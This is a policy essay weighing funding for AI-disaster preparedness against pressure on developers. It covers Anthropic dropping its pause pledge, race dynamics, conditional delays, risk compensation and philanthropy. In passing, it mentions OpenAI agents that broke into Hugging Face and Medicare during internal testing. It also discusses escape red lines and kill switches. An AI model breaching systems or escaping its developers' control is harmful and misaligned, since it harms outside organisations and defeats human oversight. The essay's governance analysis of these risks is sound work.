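Fear of rivals has already led Anthropic to weaken one of the industry's best-known promises. In the first version of its safety framework, published in 2023, the company promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the framework as saying that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that versions up to 2.2 kept the commitment.

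Anthropic dropped its pause commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a "collective action problem". The total risk depends on every developer, so if one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace. The company also worries that a developer that fell behind could no longer do useful safety research.

In its new policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For AI systems that can greatly speed up AI research, for example, it recommends that every frontier developer make a strong case that even the best-resourced states could not steal and misuse its models. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, log all critical development work and publish reports on the risks. It promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations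 only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. If it lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer promises to pause.

Anthropic's reasoning is sound if *r* is large, but the company gives no estimate of *r*. It gave up a real constraint on itself because it fears a situation that, it writes, "has not yet arisen", though it thinks the situation is likely enough to prepare for.

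Every other leader could use the same argument. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. If each company waits for the others, none will slow down, even if all would prefer to.

In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. It did so in November, when it postponed its next model's pretraining, so it could evidently tolerate at least a short delay. But campaigners can't hold Anthropic to a pause, because it never promised one.

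### Who refuses to slow down?

The US government has been openly hostile to the idea. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", and President Trump has since dismissed calls for regulation. In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed. This suggests that Meta is harder to pressure, although refusing the code is not the same as refusing to slow down.

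Chinese developers are also out of reach of most American campaigns. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that these developers were moving ahead and tuning their open-weight models for cyber tasks while some American companies slowed their releases.

The same report contains a small counterexample. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws, and it delayed publishing the model's parameters by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, giving selected security partners access in the meantime. The delay was short, and Z.ai admitted that it would have no control over the model once the parameters were published. But American campaigners had little power to demand this precaution, so it would be wrong to assume that rivals always respond to caution elsewhere by becoming more reckless.

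### Do reckless companies win?

Some people in AI safety fear a more drastic outcome, in which careful companies fall so far behind that their care no longer matters. In this scenario, a careful company spends longer on tests and turns down some profitable work. Investors prefer its reckless competitors, which build better models, and those models attract more money and help develop the next ones. Without a law requiring each new precaution, only careful companies adopt it, so every advance in safety puts them further behind.

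This requires small leads to grow into large ones, and so far there is little sign that closed models are pulling away from open-weight ones. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were behind overall by around three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, and their lag in hacking shrank on AISI's tests. If being ahead made progress much faster, open-weight models should have fallen further behind. That could still happen once AI systems do most of the research, because the company with the best model would then also have the best researchers.

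It also requires care to be expensive, which it sometimes is. In early 2026 the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over limits on military use of its models, which threatened the company's sales to federal contractors. Customers who grow impatient with a careful company can also switch to a competitor. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. Open-weight models are often cheaper as well. On hacking tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved reliably, AISI put the cost per task at $15.17 for Opus and $6.12 for GLM.

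Yet Anthropic, which has perhaps the strongest reputation for caution, has not fallen behind. Its Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest among publicly available models in Raschka's December comparison, two weeks after the company listed its shares. Caution may slow a company less than the argument assumes, or Anthropic may have stayed ahead by giving up the kinds of caution that would have slowed it most, such as its pledge to pause.

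Some precautions take almost no effort, such as giving test agents the standing instructions that OpenAI already used in its commercial products. A company that took them would lose no noticeable ground, so *r* would be close to zero. The danger of helping reckless rivals is mainly a reason to be careful about demanding long delays, especially at a single company.

A funder has to consider what a company's models can do as well as how careless the company is. Reckless companies are more dangerous than careful ones if their models are equally capable. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, one of the leading companies, and a weaker model with no safeguards might not have managed the attack.

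The argument's best-supported claim is that companies adopt voluntary precautions unevenly, as their record on the White House commitments shows. But voluntary precautions can later become compulsory. According to GovAI, safety frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. A campaign that improves one company's framework may therefore affect its competitors through legislation a few years later.

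### What a delay is worth

Supporters of pressure can reply that even a temporary delay gives defenders time, but whether it does depends on how the followers build their models. Suppose a new hacking ability would reach a leading company's model on 1 January and an open-weight model on 1 May, but the company delays its model by six weeks.

The open-weight developer may rely on *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. If it does, its version also slips by six weeks, to the middle of June, and hospitals have longer to replace vulnerable equipment. If it works independently, its version still arrives on 1 May, and defenders who had planned to use the leader's model to find flaws have 11 weeks to do so instead of 17.

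Nobody outside these companies knows how much they rely on distillation. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking than the leading American models, but that is a guess about one model. A safer demand is for a company to delay public release while giving defenders early access, as Z.ai did, because defenders then get extra weeks however much the company relies on distillation.

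### Making restraint conditional

A company could also promise to wait if its competitors do the same. Suppose three leading companies each agree to hold back their next model for 60 days if the other two do. None of them would lose ground to the others. If open-weight developers are 93 days behind at the start and keep working independently, they would still be 33 days behind when the 60 days are up.

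A second joint delay of 60 days would use up the lead, unless the lead had grown again. Leaders can therefore pause occasionally more easily than they can slow down permanently. They would also need outsiders to verify that nobody was cheating, and lawyers to make sure the agreement did not break competition law. The foundation's investigators could help with verification. They could also ask each company to state exactly what its competitors would have to do before it would pause, which would make it harder for the companies to blame each other.

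A law goes further, because it also binds companies that would never make such a promise. If it works, no rival in its territory can gain by taking fewer precautions. But its reach is limited. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework for cyber risk reviews covers certain closed models but reportedly not open ones so far. Even a compulsory American rule could do little about a model that a Chinese company had already published and people everywhere had downloaded.

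Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, conclude that only an international agreement would be enough. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that believes superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction if companies build it soon. They think today's light regulation causes companies to race each other and dangerous models to spread. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to monitor and restrict dangerous AI development everywhere, and eventually use it to halt frontier AI development.

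Such an agreement would solve the problem of rivals if every important country joined and complied. Barnett and Scher concede that it would be difficult to implement, and their ratings of each policy's risk are their own judgements. Their argument is a good reason to prefer campaigns that could lead to wider rules, but it does not show that precautions at one company are useless in the meantime, particularly if that company is the first to build something dangerous.

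### Precautions that outsiders can't see

A company under pressure has the most reason to improve what its critics can observe, such as its risk reports and the number of days it spends testing before a release. Critics can't easily see who responds to security alarms on a Saturday, although better weekend coverage might have prevented the Hugging Face breach. A longer delay before release would not have prevented it, because the breach happened during an internal test.

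Suppose a campaign persuades a company to move 20 engineers from guarding its internal tests to checking models before release. Critics would see an improvement, but the chance of an escape during testing might rise. If the company actually reduced its hazard by a tenth, instead of the fifth that it appeared to, the total risk in the original example would go up by half a point.

Anthropic's new policy makes more of its work visible by requiring the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. The reports must also cover some models that it uses only internally, including any that carry out large-scale research without human involvement. This could help outsiders notice a neglected danger, but publishing a report does not remove the danger. The company also describes its published safety goals as "not hard commitments". Campaigners should therefore ask employees and embedded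 evaluators which precautions matter most before choosing a demand, even if the resulting demand is harder to explain to the public.

### AI safety as a partisan issue

Public campaigns could also turn AI safety into one political party's cause, which would make a law harder to pass. American opinion on climate change split by party in this way. In the late 1990s, about half of Republicans and half of Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about four in ten Republicans did. Environmental campaigns may have contributed to the split, but so did politicians and companies that opposed regulation, and it is hard to tell how much each mattered.

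AI policy had not divided in this way by July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. More signs of division have appeared since then. Many Republicans have dismissed regulation, and some politicians on the left have called for a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

Republican votes matter a great deal while Trump can veto a bill, because overriding him takes 67 votes in the Senate alone. Suppose 52 Democratic and 16 Republican senators support a safety law, one more than needed. If an angry campaign made the law a test of party loyalty and half of those Republicans dropped out, the remaining 60 votes would be too few to override a veto, even if the Democrats supported the law more strongly than before.

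Avoiding publicity would also weaken the campaign, since companies and politicians can easily ignore a demand that few people have heard of. Campaigners can lower the risk of partisanship by criticising specific conduct that voters of either party can object to, such as hiding a break-in for a month. They can also recruit critics whom conservatives trust, such as former military officers, and avoid tying AI safety to unrelated causes. The foundation could ask its second applicant which Republican offices it has worked with, and how it would respond if one party adopted its campaign as a slogan.

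## Does pursuing one strategy help or weaken the other?

The two-hazard example assumed that a response team changes only the response. In practice, AI executives and the politicians who decide whether to regulate them will know that the team exists. If this makes them less cautious, the foundation loses part of the benefit it paid for. This loss would add to the diminishing joint returns, which occur even if nobody behaves differently.

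### Would developers take more risks?

People sometimes take more risks when something protects them, which economists call *risk compensation*. Some economists argued that drivers required to wear seat belts would drive less carefully, though the evidence is mixed.

In the two-hazard example, the preparedness grant lowered the total risk from 7.75% to 6.15%. Developers would cancel that benefit if they became careless enough to make both hazards 26% more likely to start. A 5% increase would cancel about a fifth of it.

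Better defences give a developer a financial reason to be less careful only if they would save it money. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has to pay for any damage it causes. If hospitals and power companies could limit the damage from an attack to $10 billion instead of $50 billion, the company would owe $40 billion less and have less reason to prevent the attack. But a catastrophe would bankrupt the company whether it did $3 trillion of damage or a good response limited the damage to $1 trillion, so the response would save it nothing. Where money is the motive, risk compensation should therefore be weaker for catastrophes than for medium-sized incidents.

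Executives who fear causing a pandemic might release a riskier model once cities had cleaner air and faster vaccines. That could be reasonable if the defences worked, since they would make the model less dangerous, but it would be a mistake if the executives were relying on untested plans. A funder can make that mistake less likely by publishing the results of drills, including poor results.

### What did the climate experiments find?

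Many climate campaigners once avoided talking about adaptation because of a similar worry, that measures such as flood defences would make people less willing to cut emissions. Researchers have since tested whether this happens, and have run similar tests on *solar geoengineering*, cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space.

*Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) reports one of the most careful tests, with 2,284 Americans. Some read a neutral text about solar geoengineering, some read about ordinary ways to cut emissions, and others read about racism. Everyone also read about abortion and gene editing, to hide the study's purpose. Participants earned up to 30 pence by answering questions about the texts, which they could keep or give to one of three charities, including one that worked on climate change. They could also click a link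 to a climate petition.

Reading about geoengineering made no significant difference to donations, petition clicks or support for a carbon tax. Of those who had read about it, 15.4% gave to the climate charity, compared with 14.8% of those who had read about racism. The figures for petition clicks were 15.3% and 15.8%, and average support for a carbon tax was 3.71 and 3.80 on a five-point scale.

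Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo found no detectable effect, and their tests rule out a change of five percentage points or more in the share of people who gave to the climate charity. But only about 15% chose that charity, so a five-point fall would have meant losing a third of its donors. Judging by their standard errors, a fall of more than about three points is unlikely, but even a three-point fall would be almost a fifth of its donors. The result is reassuring, but the study could have missed a modest effect.

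Other experiments asked about similar choices:

| Participants | What they read or could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2,509 Americans | A balanced text about solar geoengineering | No significant change in support for eight policies to cut emissions |
| 800 Britons | A text about adapting to climate change, or one about cutting emissions | No overall difference; people with little concern about the climate were more willing to act after the text on adaptation |
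| 201 Americans | A carbon tax alone, or a carbon tax and a green-energy default | Support for the tax was 70% when it was the only option and 55% when the default was available |
| 321 graduates of a public policy school | The same two policies, in different orders | 76% supported the tax if asked about it first, and 59% if asked about the default first |

Learning about another way to cope with climate change did not make people less keen on cutting emissions. But they were less keen on a carbon tax when they voted on it with a green-energy default also on offer. The default would sign households up for renewable electricity unless they opted out. It costs people almost nothing and does far less than the tax.

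A further test suggests that people treated the green-energy default as a substitute for the carbon tax. Offering a default for retirement savings, which has nothing to do with the climate, did not change support for the tax. In another version, 60% supported the tax after considering the green-energy default, compared with 72% of those who had also read how little the default would achieve. Reading this did not reduce support for the default.

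Evidence on adaptation itself is thinner. In *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015) described an irrigation technology to some people as protection against drought and to others as a way to cut emissions or save water. In the first experiment, political moderates who read about drought gave climate change a higher priority than those who read the other descriptions. The effect did not appear in the second experiment, but neither experiment produced evidence that discussing adaptation lowers support for cutting emissions.

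### Do the results carry over to AI?

The findings about geoengineering apply best to public opinion. A voter who hears that hospitals are preparing for AI-run cyberattacks may conclude that the danger is real, much as some people worried more about the climate after reading about geoengineering. But opinions about AI may be easier to change than opinions about the climate, because people have had less time to form them. The findings also come from people reading a one-page text, which is very different from years of lobbying.

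The carbon tax experiments are closer to the choice in Congress. A bill to fund response exercises would be cheap and popular, like the green-energy default, while a bill that let officials stop a dangerous training run would impose large costs on powerful companies. Senators who voted for the exercises could tell voters that they had dealt with AI. The experiment that restored support for the tax suggests that preparedness groups could counter this by saying plainly what their plans cannot do. For example, a team that rehearses for attacks on hospitals could tell Congress that it has no reliable way to stop an AI system that has already spread around the world.

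Fear that preparation will make developers careless can also do harm. *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2022) reports an experiment in which groups of players tried to prevent a simulated climate disaster, with one player as the policymaker. The other players did not reduce their efforts when geoengineering was available, but policymakers expected them to and were therefore less willing to use it. A funder who refused to pay for hospital backups for fear that OpenAI would become careless might be making the same mistake.

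### When companies pay for resilience

Companies can use voluntary action to prevent a law. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this on voters, environmental activists and government officials. They asked about support for strict rules, such as a ban on plastic food packaging, then described what companies might do voluntarily and asked again. Modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less supportive of strict rules.

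The number of companies that took part mattered more than how much each one did. Malhotra (2019) reports simulations in which supporters of strict rules prevailed in 68% of cases when companies did nothing. That fell to 16% if every company joined a weak programme, such as using 30% recycled plastic, and to 4% if every company joined a demanding one. The simulations don't forecast real votes, and people fear plastic packaging less than they fear AI. But the results suggest that an industry can do a lot to protect itself from strict rules if all its companies make small changes.

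The White House Accord of September 2026 fits this pattern, because six leading companies made promises that nobody can enforce. A joint fund for resilience could too. If every large developer paid a little towards protecting hospitals from cyberattacks, the hospitals would benefit, but the companies could also cite the fund to argue against proposed laws. That risk is smaller if an independent body chooses the projects and stays free to criticise the donors.

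In other American experiments, companies' announcements of new practices could increase public support for making those practices compulsory, depending on people's politics. In a model by Egorov and Harstad (2017), companies that face no active regulator make voluntary changes to prevent or end boycotts, which benefits activists. When a regulator is active, companies make these changes to forestall public rules, which leaves activists worse off. Campaigners may therefore have been right to accept companies' promises while a federal law was out of reach, but they should be warier now that a new Congress is about to take over.

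### How each strategy can help the other

Campaigners can use incident reports to make more specific requests. Before the Hugging Face breach, they could do little more than ask OpenAI to test its agents safely. Now they can ask every developer to adopt OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by searching its old logs, so campaigners can also ask how often each developer searches its own.

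Better detection gives regulators evidence. An official who wants to halt a training run will probably have to persuade a judge, and the developer will hold most of the records. Logs from cloud companies and victims would let the official check the developer's account. The response team needs the same logs to find copies of an escaped agent, so one monitoring system can serve both purposes.

These purposes can also conflict, because a company that expects a fine has a reason to keep quiet. American aviation has a partial solution. Pilots who unintentionally break a rule can report it to NASA, which removes their names and passes on the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty if they report within ten days. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes. AI developers could likewise report near-misses to a body with no power to punish them, and report break-ins that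 harmed outsiders to a regulator.

Pressure can also make companies pay for defences, as it did in the oil industry. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. The following year Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which required double hulls on new tankers and made operators write plans for responding to spills. A tax of five cents a barrel helped pay for clean-ups. A similar law for AI could require developers to isolate their tests, share warnings with potential victims and pay into a fund for hospitals and small agencies. Preparedness groups have good reason to support the campaign for such a law, since it could raise far more money than any foundation would give them.

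### Do disasters lead to lasting rules?

Even a severe AI incident may not produce the laws that campaigners have failed to win. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared natural disasters with changes in disaster policy in 85 countries over eight years. Countries with more frequent or more severe disasters were generally no more likely to improve their policies. AI incidents might have a stronger effect, because voters can blame a company for an escaped AI agent but not for an earthquake.

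Industrial disasters have a mixed record of leading to stricter safety rules. In 2010 an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused a much larger spill than the *Exxon Valdez* had in Alaska, but Congress never passed a major law on drilling safety. The Interior Department tightened its own rules in 2016 and loosened some of them three years later.

Legislators had already done much of the work on several laws that were passed after disasters. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. Congress had been arguing about a new drug law since 1933, and passed one in 1938. Congress also set up the fund for oil spills in 1986, but authorised the tax to finance it and the spending from it only after the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

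A bill drafted before a disaster may not address what caused it. In 1962 Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects abroad. Congress then revised and passed a stalled bill by Senator Estes Kefauver that had grown out of hearings on drug prices. Its best-known provision required manufacturers to prove that their drugs work. But thalidomide's problem was its danger, and American regulators had already refused to approve it.

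Even good rules can weaken as memories fade. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress imposed stricter supervision on banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 it raised the main threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, whose assets were between the two thresholds, collapsed in 2023. These cases suggest that draft rules written before a disaster can matter a great deal, but they don't show how often disasters lead to reform, because the successes are easier to remember.

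### Planning a slowdown in advance

This is the argument for a hybrid strategy, in which people plan how to slow AI development before there is enough support to do it. Slowing development is part of the strategy of pressing developers, but planning it in advance resembles preparing for an emergency.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues for such a plan in *What would actually reduce AI risk*. He thinks a significant slowdown is unlikely now, but that support for one will grow as AI becomes more powerful and less popular, and could grow suddenly after an incident such as an AI system escaping. He is unsure whether an indefinite pause is feasible or even desirable, but he thinks one extra year would mean giving up much less and could be very valuable if it came just as AI systems became able to improve themselves.

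A usable plan would need at least four parts, and some of them take years to prepare.

Todd wants governments and companies to agree on *red lines*, dangerous behaviours that would set off a prearranged response. He worries that people will otherwise get used to capabilities that would have alarmed them two years earlier. A red line could be an agent copying itself onto outside computers and surviving there for 24 hours, or a model doing most of a developer's research without human help. An escape would be easier to explain to voters, but the research capability would give more warning. A plan that relied only on escapes would fail if the first serious one was unstoppable.

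Someone must have the legal authority to order the slowdown. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should prepare to regulate AI without yet deciding which restrictions to impose. Nobody knows which rules will be best, but capable institutions take a long time to build. They recommend reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, government testing of models, secure ways for allies to share information, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. For example, a law that covered only models above a fixed amount of training computation would miss dangerous ones once developers learned to train them with less.

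Winter and Bullock expect these measures to cost taxpayers money but burden companies only negligibly. That is plausible for whistleblower channels but less so for compulsory testing, which could delay a release. They also want to avoid overregulation in the short term, so their proposals could become another easy substitute. A senator might vote for more government expertise and then oppose every use of it. To prevent this, the law could specify in advance which findings require a public decision and by when.

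**Verification.** Each company and each country will want proof that its rivals have slowed down too. Todd considers a pause impractical without a way to check. Embedded evaluators could watch what a company trains, and inspectors could compare a data centre's electricity use with the work it reports. Todd adds that designers could build chips that let people track and switch off computing power, which would also help against an escaped system. But if companies replaced a fifth of their chips each year, 60% would still lack this feature after two years. Governments could start with a rehearsal, in which two developers stop training for a weekend and inspectors try to confirm it.

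Todd argues that a slowdown would have to include China, and that China has more reason to agree because it is behind. That reasoning holds if Chinese leaders expect the United States to pull further ahead. If they think they are catching up, they have less reason to agree, because a freeze would preserve the American lead. Recent measurements of open-weight models show little sign that the gap is growing. Dialogue is still worthwhile, since governments can agree quickly when they have earlier work to build on. Five months after the April 1986 Chernobyl disaster, they adopted a convention on warning each other about nuclear accidents, which built on guidelines from 1985.

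Having a plan matters because support for a slowdown may not last. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 30% chance that an opportunity for a slowdown will arise in the next five years, and that governments have a 40% chance of using it if they have a plan ready and a 10% chance if they don't. The plan then raises the chance of a slowdown by nine percentage points, so it could be worth funding even if it will probably never be used.

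Planning also has risks. Developers who expect a freeze may hurry to finish training before it starts, much as some North Carolina landowners felled their pines early to keep endangered woodpeckers from settling there and bringing logging restrictions. A government could also use the plan against a company it disliked, so the triggers should apply to every developer and a court should be able to review each order.

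### Companies are preparing for the same moment

AI companies have reached a similar conclusion about timing. On 9 October, Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through how the public and politicians might turn on them after a catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI said it runs such exercises but does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

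Many people in the industry told Curi that they expected a major event within six to twelve months. The report does not give a number, and people who talk to journalists may not be typical. But the companies' planning is useful evidence of what they expect politicians to do. The companies assumed that Democrats would do well in the midterm elections, which happened, and would then move fast to shut down AI. They also expected obstacles to a shutdown, including divisions among Democrats, the economy's dependence on AI spending, and the open-weight models already released.

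The planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. Curi writes that executives know regulation cannot pass now but want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a catastrophe. Some of this could help, because a legislator who understands open-weight models is less likely to vote for a rule that ignores them. But the companies also have an interest in weak rules, and the federal bill that Anthropic drafted shows how hard it could be to use a power to halt training.

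A proposal to require a kill switch in advanced AI systems already has support from both parties and some of the industry, although experts doubt that anyone could turn off every system. After an AI disaster, it could easily pass because it was ready, as the thalidomide bill did. Campaigners who want something better need to have a complete draft, with sponsors in both parties, before a disaster happens.

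## Where would more money or staff do the most good?

The foundation's $10 million could make a large difference in some parts of this field but would make little in others. To tell which, the foundation has to find out what other funders already pay for, what they are likely to pay for soon, and whether the work is short of money.

### Who pays for preparedness?

Much of the new money for preparedness comes from OpenAI and from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor (2026) promised that the foundation would invest at least $1 billion over the following year in life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. By June the resilience programme was finalising its first grants, worth more than $130 million, according to *Resilience in the age of AI* by the programme's head, Wojciech Zaremba. The foundation also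 expects to spend $25 billion on resilience and curing diseases "in the years ahead", but Zaremba does not say how it will divide that sum.

Only part of the $130 million is for preparedness. The programme covers biosecurity, cyber defence, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. If the grants were split equally among these four areas, about $65 million would go to biosecurity and cyber defence. That is about half of the more than $125 million the OpenAI Foundation announced in September for health data alone (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026, *Public Data for Health*). On 1 October the foundation's website still linked to Zaremba's essay as the resilience programme's latest news, so the foundation had probably not yet named the recipients.

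OpenAI itself has a larger programme. *OpenAI, program de 1 miliard de dolari pentru apărarea infrastructurii critice* (Vlădescu, 2026) reports that the company is putting $1 billion into helping water and energy suppliers, local governments and regional banks defend themselves against cyberattacks. The help includes training, technical support and cheaper access to OpenAI's models. If OpenAI counts model access at the price customers pay, the programme costs it less than $1 billion. Model access can't replace an old control system at a waterworks, and OpenAI acknowledges that physical systems and a shortage of specialists remain serious obstacles. OpenAI also offers vetted developers and US government partners a specialised model for defending against biological threats, described in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

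Funders with no stake in a developer are giving less. The Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced $100 million over five years to protect power grids, water systems and hospitals, reduce risks from biotechnology and quantum computing, and help governments write rules. Some industry grants are much smaller. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that shared just over $5 million, including one at the California Institute of Technology to detect biological threats.

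### Who pays for pressure?

The largest known sums for pressing developers to be more careful have gone to political work. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that promotes AI safeguards to voters and politicians of both parties. Its opponents have more money. Leading the Future, a network of political groups that opposes strict AI laws, started in August 2025 with over $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

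Figures on watchdogs' money and staff are incomplete. The Future of Life Institute, which grades developers on safety, is unusually rich because Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it coins worth about $665 million in 2021. METR, the evaluation group, received about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which pools large donations. Encode, a nonprofit that worked on California's Senate Bill 53, had only three full-time staff in 2025.

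At $200,000 per person per year, the foundation's $10 million could employ ten investigators and lawyers for five years. That would more than quadruple a group of Encode's size, whereas the same sum would add 1% to OpenAI's cyber programme. The best projects for pressing developers to be more careful are therefore less likely to already have a funder. The investigators and lawyers wouldn't necessarily do more good, though, because the field may be small for lack of good projects.

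Todd roughly estimates that thousands of people work full-time on reducing the main risks from AI, compared with more than 100,000 trying to make AI arrive faster. The first figure includes alignment researchers, so the number working on preparedness or pressure must be smaller.

### Why do governments neglect readiness?

Governments have far more money than any foundation, but they have a political reason to spend too little on preparedness. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American election results with federal spending on natural disasters in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009). Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not for spending on preparedness. Yet by their estimate, $1 spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

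People remember who paid to replace a roof lost in a storm, but not the official whose flood barrier kept the water out, because for most of them nothing happened. The $15 figure comes from storms, floods and similar disasters, so a funder can't apply it to AI incidents. The incentive to favor relief over prevention probably carries over, and may be stronger for AI, since floods at least return often enough to remind voters why they need barriers.

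Politicians who vote for tougher rules on developers are also trying to prevent something voters will never see if the rules work, but they can win credit for the vote itself. When Anthropic explained its $20 million gift, it cited a poll in which 69% of Americans said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, add another explanation. To improve resilience, Congress has to pass laws and provide money, and agencies then have to build warning systems and get information to thousands of hospitals and utilities. The US government does such things badly because, over decades, it has accumulated too many procedures and too many people who can block a decision. Restricting a few AI companies looks easier because the president can sometimes do it alone. It is also "morally satisfying", they write, because the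 burden falls on the companies that created the risk.

Both explanations fit what happened to America's cyber defences. CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025. Its funding for the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which warns state and local governments about cyberattacks, also ended that September. A year later, according to Vlădescu, OpenAI was starting a pilot project with the centre to train local security staff to use its models. OpenAI was helping to fill a gap the government had left, although its own agents had broken into several organisations.

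Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, argues in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money* that philanthropy works best when it funds experiments that a legislature can later adopt on a larger scale. For example, the foundation could pay three cities to rehearse a simultaneous cyberattack on their hospitals, publish how long each took to recover, and give Congress a costed plan for the rest of the country. Congress might still ignore the plan, for the reasons Healy and Malhotra give, but a plan with results from a senator's own state would be harder to ignore than a report.

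### How much AI money is coming?

Donors who became rich from AI may soon pay for much of this. Spear's' *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy* gives two forecasts. Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, expects AI wealth to add $37 billion to $100 billion a year in intended giving. *The Economist* estimated that the Anthropic and OpenAI share listings could release a total of $430 billion for charity.

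Several large pledges support these forecasts:

- Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares in the company, worth $112 billion at the price when it listed, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.
- Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a new fund, subject to stockholders' approval. At the listing's $1.5 trillion valuation, that would be $75 billion. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half.
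- The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, values the stake at about $130 billion, though 26% of the $852 billion at which investors valued OpenAI in the spring would be about $220 billion.

It is much less certain how much of this will reach anyone soon. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told Asterisk (which his organisation helps to fund) that donors linked to OpenAI and Anthropic might have about $400 billion for charity and give away 10% a year, or $40 billion. He stressed that both numbers were highly uncertain. Reich replied that wealthy people have tended to give only 1% to 1.5% a year, which would reduce the annual total to between $4 billion and $6 billion.

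Donors can also put money in a *donor-advised fund*, a charitable account that a sponsoring organisation manages for them. They take the tax deduction now and decide later where the money goes. Fortune (2026) reports that these accounts hold over $300 billion and pay out about a quarter of it each year. That rate is fairly high, but it is an average, and individual accounts can go decades without making a grant because the law sets no minimum payout.

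Most of the money will probably go to other causes. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* collects proposals for spending it on global poverty and health, including vaccines for the world's poorest people. If 1% of $40 billion a year went to preparing for AI catastrophes, that would still be $400 million, three times the OpenAI Foundation's first resilience grants. At Reich's lower rate, it would be $40 million to $60 million.

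KSL reports that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Berger therefore advises donors who can spend now to do so faster, because they can fill gaps that others may fill later and build organisations that can use the larger sums later. This is good advice for preparedness. A grant that trained 30 people to run emergency exercises in early 2027 could let a much bigger donor pay for hundreds of exercises the following year.

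### Can a developer's money press developers?

If donors linked to AI developers are going to pay for preparedness, a foundation with no such link might do more good by funding pressure on developers. Those donors are unlikely to support that work, since a company has little reason to fund its own critics.

The OpenAI Foundation has a conflict of interest. If an investigation into careless testing lowered OpenAI's value by 1%, the foundation would lose $1.3 billion on Olson's estimate of its stake, ten times what its resilience programme was giving in first grants. An Anthropic employee who gives shares to charity faces a milder version of the same conflict. The company matches such gifts with more of its own shares, so until it sells them, the charity or fund that receives them also has a reason to want the price to rise.

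Anthropic says that none of the Anthropic shares in its new fund will pay for lobbying or political giving in any country. The fund could still support journalists, or lawyers who advise employees, but it can't finance a campaign for a law. This limit may still be wise, since few people would want an AI company to spend $75 billion on politics.

Zaremba uses electricity to illustrate the independent bodies that AI needs, including Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products. He doesn't mention that fire insurers paid for its early work in 1894. They did so because they lost money when buildings burned down. The laboratory could be strict about faulty wiring because its funders wanted fewer fires, even if that reduced sales of electrical goods.

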